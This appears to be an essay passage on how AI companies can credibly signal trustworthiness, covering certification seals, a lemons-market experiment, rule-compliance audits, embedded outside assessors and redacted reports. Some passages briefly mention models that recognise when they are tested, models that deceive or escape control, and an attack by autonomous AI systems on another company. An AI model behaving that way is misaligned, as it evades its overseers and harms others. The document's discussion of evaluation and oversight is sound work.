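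A high price alone doesn't make a sign of consideration informative. A $500,000 membership fee costs careful and careless companies the same, and a company that has saved money by skipping safety tests may find the fee easier to pay.

The cost can also come later, if someone exposes a false claim. Suppose a lie would bring a company $1 million, but exposure would cost it $10 million. If the chance of exposure is 5 percent, the expected cost is $500,000, so lying is profitable. If the chance rises to 20 percent, the expected cost is $2 million and the company can expect to lose money by lying. Occasional tests by journalists, campaigners and regulators can therefore make statements more believable, even those from companies that nobody has tested.

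Liao and Sundar (2022) apply a similar idea to AI in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*. They call a cue warranted if it reflects what the system is really like, and expensive if an untrustworthy system would find it hard to display. A small company's honest description of its own tests is warranted but not expensive, because a dishonest competitor could copy the text in a minute. Once enough competitors have done so, customers have no reason to believe the original either. A failure rate measured by an outside laboratory is harder to copy.

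### The TRUSTe seal

TRUSTe sold one of the best-known privacy seals on the early web. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), Benjamin Edelman compared TRUSTe's list of certified sites with results from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested sites for problems such as spyware and spam. By this measure, 5.4 percent of certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 percent of uncertified ones. By Bayes' rule, untrustworthy sites were a little over twice as likely as trustworthy ones to carry the seal, so seeing it should have slightly lowered a visitor's trust.

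Edelman's explanation is that TRUSTe did little to verify what applicants told it, so a bad site could get the seal almost as easily as a good one. A bad site also had more to gain, because a site that is unknown or that people have reason to doubt needs a seal to attract customers, and a well-known shop doesn't. Spence's condition fails when a seal is about equally easy for every company to get and is most valuable to the least trustworthy ones.

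The finding calls for some caution because almost 95 percent of certified sites were fine, and SiteAdvisor tested for some things that TRUSTe had never promised to check. But BBBOnline, a rival seal with somewhat stricter requirements, did seem to identify slightly better sites, which fits the explanation.

In 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission accused TRUSTe of skipping more than 1,000 of the yearly checks it advertised between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe settled for $200,000, which is less than $200 for each missed check. A proper check may well have cost more than that, though the damage to TRUSTe's reputation probably cost it more than the settlement did. Visitors could not have noticed the missing checks, since the seal looked the same with or without them.

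### A market full of bad AI systems

In what economists call a market for lemons, buyers can't tell good products from bad ones. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) built a small one in *When Life Gives You AI* to see how people choose between AI systems they know little about.

Their 330 participants each made 30 decisions about whether a picture of skin showed cancer, whether to approve a loan or whether a hotel review was fake. Each time, they could answer themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90 percent of the time and bad ones 15 percent. (One sentence in the paper gives 15 percent as the bad systems' error rate, but the payoffs only make sense if it is their accuracy.) Participants earned a bonus for every correct answer. After each decision, they found out whether it was right and got a new set of ten systems, so they couldn't stay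 with one that had worked.

Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad. The researchers also varied what people could see:

- with no disclosure, they saw only the systems' names;
- with partial disclosure, they also saw each system's accuracy score from earlier testing, which was high for every good system and for a third of the bad ones;
- with full disclosure, they also saw a rating of the data behind each system, which removed any doubt about which ones were good.

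So a low score always meant a bad system, while a high score was three times as common among good systems as among bad ones. The ratio is the same in the consultation example, where 90 percent of strong developers and 30 percent of weak ones published a report. How likely a high-scoring system was to be good depended on how common bad systems were.

| Bad systems, of ten | Chance that a high-scoring system is good | Right answers from a system picked at random | Right answers from a high-scoring system |
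|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 87.5% | 67.5% | 80.6% |
| Six | 66.7% | 45.0% | 65.0% |
| Nine | 25.0% | 22.5% | 33.8% |

*Calculated from the design of the experiment.*

Based on earlier studies, the researchers expected people to be right about 55 percent of the time on their own. With three bad systems, people should therefore have used the AI whether or not they saw scores. With six, they should have used it only if they could pick a high-scoring system. With nine, they should not have used even a high-scoring system.

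Seeing the scores changed which systems people chose, but not how often they chose one. Whether there were three, six or nine bad systems, people who saw scores picked bad ones less often than people who saw only names. This gave them about 1.2 more right answers in every ten with three bad systems, and about 0.8 more with six. With nine, the gain was about 0.3, which could easily be due to chance. Erlei and colleagues note that the scores made up for doubling the number of bad systems from three to six.

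People were much worse at deciding whether to use the AI at all. With no or partial disclosure, they handed over about 60 percent of decisions when three systems were bad, 48 percent when six were and 33 percent when nine were. They were right to hand over fewer decisions as the number of bad systems rose, but the last figure should have been close to zero. They also overestimated the number of bad systems when there were few and underestimated it when there were many, and 30 rounds of feedback hardly corrected this.

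Full disclosure produced the opposite mistake. Participants could see which system was right 90 percent of the time, but they let it make only 57.7 percent of their decisions. By answering the rest themselves, they got about five fewer right answers in 30. The researchers suggest that people may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted the AI, but the experiment can't separate these explanations.

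The 57.7 percent comes from a single group of 30 people, all in the market where nine in ten systems were bad. People in that market may be warier of the one good system than they would be elsewhere, so the figure may not hold for full disclosure in general.

The partial scores also had advantages over a badge on a website. They were always truthful, and only people who understood a tutorial explaining them could take part. They also measured accuracy, whereas most signs of consideration are at best indirect evidence of it. Still, the experiment is the clearest evidence that an imperfect sign can improve people's choices. Bad systems carried the sign less often, and people chose better systems because they could see which ones had it.

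### Records of what a consultation changed

Even a careless company can easily write "developed with patients." A record of what the patients said and what the company did about each point is harder to fake, because every patient who took part can check it against their memory. The record is even more useful if it lists the suggestions the company rejected, with reasons.

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in various countries how its models should behave, compared their answers with its published rules, and reported which suggestions it had adopted and which it hadn't. Readers can check the rules for the changes.

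Such a record can still make the company look more responsive than it was. The company could accept 20 suggestions about wording and reject the only important one, or credit patients with changes it had already planned. If it published its plan before the consultation, readers could compare that with the final version and see which changes it had already planned.

Expert reviews sometimes leave a record that outsiders can check. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic. It published its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on how they differed, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report to match. Outsiders can't repeat the review, because METR had seen non-public material, but they can see whether the expected changes appeared.

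### Testing a model against its published rules

OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers publish rules for how their models should behave. Anyone with access to a model can test whether it follows these rules, which sets them apart from most statements of principle.

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI models follow their developers' rules. The researchers took more than 100 statements from those rules, generated questions to test each one, and put the questions to 16 models from six developers. The developers' own models judged whether the answers complied. Even by this favorable standard, the researchers found compliance gaps of up to 20 percent. The results are less certain because an AI judge may misread a rule or share the weaknesses of the model it is judging.

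An audit of this kind can find failures that ordinary use can't. In the earlier example of two medical chatbots, which gave dangerous answers once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 questions, 200 good answers told a user almost nothing about which one they had. An auditor who asks 5,000 questions and finds no dangerous answers has far better evidence that it is the safer one:

$$\frac{0.9999^{5000}}{0.999^{5000}} \approx \frac{0.61}{0.0067} \approx 90$$

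to one. This assumes that the auditor's questions resemble what users ask and that the auditor recognises a dangerous answer.

The rules also have to be specific enough that people can tell when they are broken. A developer whose chatbot often fails to ask about kidney disease can safely promise to "act responsibly", but takes a risk by promising that the chatbot will never suggest a dose without asking about it. Even a specific rule does little if nobody tests whether the chatbot follows it, as OpenAI found with the GPT-4o update it withdrew.

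Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive AI, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model also miss harm done while a company is still developing a model or using it internally. It adds that many risks depend on the company's procedures as well as on the model, and that models may recognise when someone is testing them. Its main example is an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, another AI company. Apollo says the problem arose long before outsiders usually test a model. Apollo wants to do the kind of work it recommends, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its reasons don't depend on that interest.

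### Assessors inside the companies

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said they would let outside assessors work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. This should be riskier for a company with something to hide, because the assessors are more likely to find something embarrassing. That difference in risk meets Spence's condition only if the assessors can see enough to find the problem and can publish what they find.

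Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. METR publishes its own results, which Anthropic can't veto, though it can require some redactions.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their tasks are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine efforts to control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. The assessors publish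 independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

Critics say this isn't what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx points out that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation, which could deter employees with something awkward to report.

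OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme, which OpenAI set up voluntarily, and considers the four organisations good choices, but he says the programme falls short of Altman's pledge.

Readers could learn little about how the two companies differ from the September pledges, because both companies made them and doing so was easy. The signed terms are more informative because they differ, and broad access exposes a company to more risk than narrow access does. But a narrow pilot is weak evidence that OpenAI has something to hide, because security and trade secrets are also reasons to limit what outsiders see.

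What the assessors study also matters. Most of this work concerns whether advanced models could deceive people, escape control or speed up AI research dangerously. Many people worry about these risks, but a patient who hears that outside experts work inside Anthropic learns almost nothing about how the company stores medical questions or how often its chatbot gets a dose wrong.

### Who chooses and pays

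TRUSTe took fees from the websites it certified. AI companies likewise choose their own assessors, and Anthropic also pays for some of the work. Before METR's team arrived, Anthropic had named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Accenture is also the largest business user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither existed yet.

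In its October announcement, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is big enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but it uses Anthropic's product so widely that it has reason to stay on good terms with the company. Nothing suggests that Accenture would hide a problem, but a customer can't tell a friendly assessor's clean report from a strict assessor's, just as visitors couldn't tell a checked TRUSTe site from an unchecked one.

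Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Even a modest standard would help customers, because they could compare two companies' reports without studying both contracts.

### What redactions do to a report

Suppose half of all companies have strong safeguards and half have weak ones, and an assessor would find a serious problem at 10 percent of the strong companies and 80 percent of the weak ones. The assessor would then give clean reports to 90 percent of the strong companies and 20 percent of the weak ones, so a clean report should raise a reader's confidence that a company is strong from 50 to 82 percent.

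If companies quietly remove serious problems from half of the reports that contain one, 60 percent of weak companies and 95 percent of strong ones have clean reports. A clean report then raises the belief that a company is strong from 50 percent to only 61 percent. If companies can remove every serious problem, all reports are clean and belief stays at 50 percent. The assessors could be equally skilled and honest in all three cases.

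This makes the terms of publication as important as access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, reported that both companies then sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they were worried about trade secrets. Another person told Reuters that the information companies want to protect can overlap with what people need to judge a model's risk.

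METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

METR could, however, say that Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether any findings depended on the missing material, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also shared its main conclusions about risk freely. Those conclusions are hardly flattering to Anthropic, which makes it more believable that the company did not control them. Apollo Research has negotiated a similar right to publicly explain the limits of its work at OpenAI.

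Readers still can't check how METR got from the evidence to its conclusions, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. When a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied that the company could not give even the committee the full report. White accepted that this made it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

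The public therefore has to trust METR's ability and integrity instead of Anthropic's. That is an improvement as long as METR has less reason to reassure people than Anthropic does, but the public still relies heavily on one organisation's judgement. A second assessor that saw the same evidence and reached its own conclusion would reduce this problem without revealing any trade secrets.

### When the proof is sound and the claim is too narrow

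Some researchers hope to use mathematics to avoid relying on anyone's judgement. A company can use cryptography to prove certain facts about a model without revealing the model, for example that the version it offers customers is the one that passed an audit. *Don't Trust the Process* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2026) argues that such methods can undermine the accountability they are meant to provide. Designers of these methods have to make simplifying assumptions to turn a messy governance problem into something a computer can verify. According to the paper, these assumptions contain systematic fallacies, which dishonest companies can exploit, and people then place misguided trust in the process.

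A bank could prove, with flawless cryptography, that its loan model approves men and women at equal rates on a certain set of test cases. But if the bank chose the test cases, it could have picked ones that hide unequal approval rates. And if the real harm falls on people born abroad, a proof about gender doesn't address it. Meta could likewise have proved that no advertiser targeted jobs by gender, and its algorithm would still have shown the mechanics' job almost entirely to men.

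Verification ensures that nobody can send the sign falsely. But if 90 percent of strong companies and 90 percent of weak ones can truthfully prove the same narrow claim, then by Bayes' rule the proof should not change anyone's belief about whether a company is strong. It may well do so anyway, because a mathematical proof sounds more conclusive than a promise. A weak company could then gain more trust by proving something unimportant than by making a vague statement that people would have doubted.

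This is a strong objection to treating verification as sufficient, but verification is still worth keeping because a proof that the audited model is the one in use prevents a company from having a careful model tested and then selling a cheaper one. Paris and colleagues don't reject verification either, and call for rigorous methods, including non-technical ones.

The remedy is to let someone other than the company decide what it has to prove. Applicants who think the bank treated them unfairly could say which comparisons matter to them, and a regulator could choose test cases the bank hasn't seen. The bank would then have to publish how its model did on the comparisons the applicants chose, so anyone could check the result of consulting them.

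The same objection applies to assessors with a narrow task. Transluce could find that OpenAI's tests for deception are excellent without examining whether ChatGPT is safe for a teenager in distress, and a reader could still take the finding to mean that it is. Assessors can guard against this by naming, near the top of their report, the main harms they did not look for.
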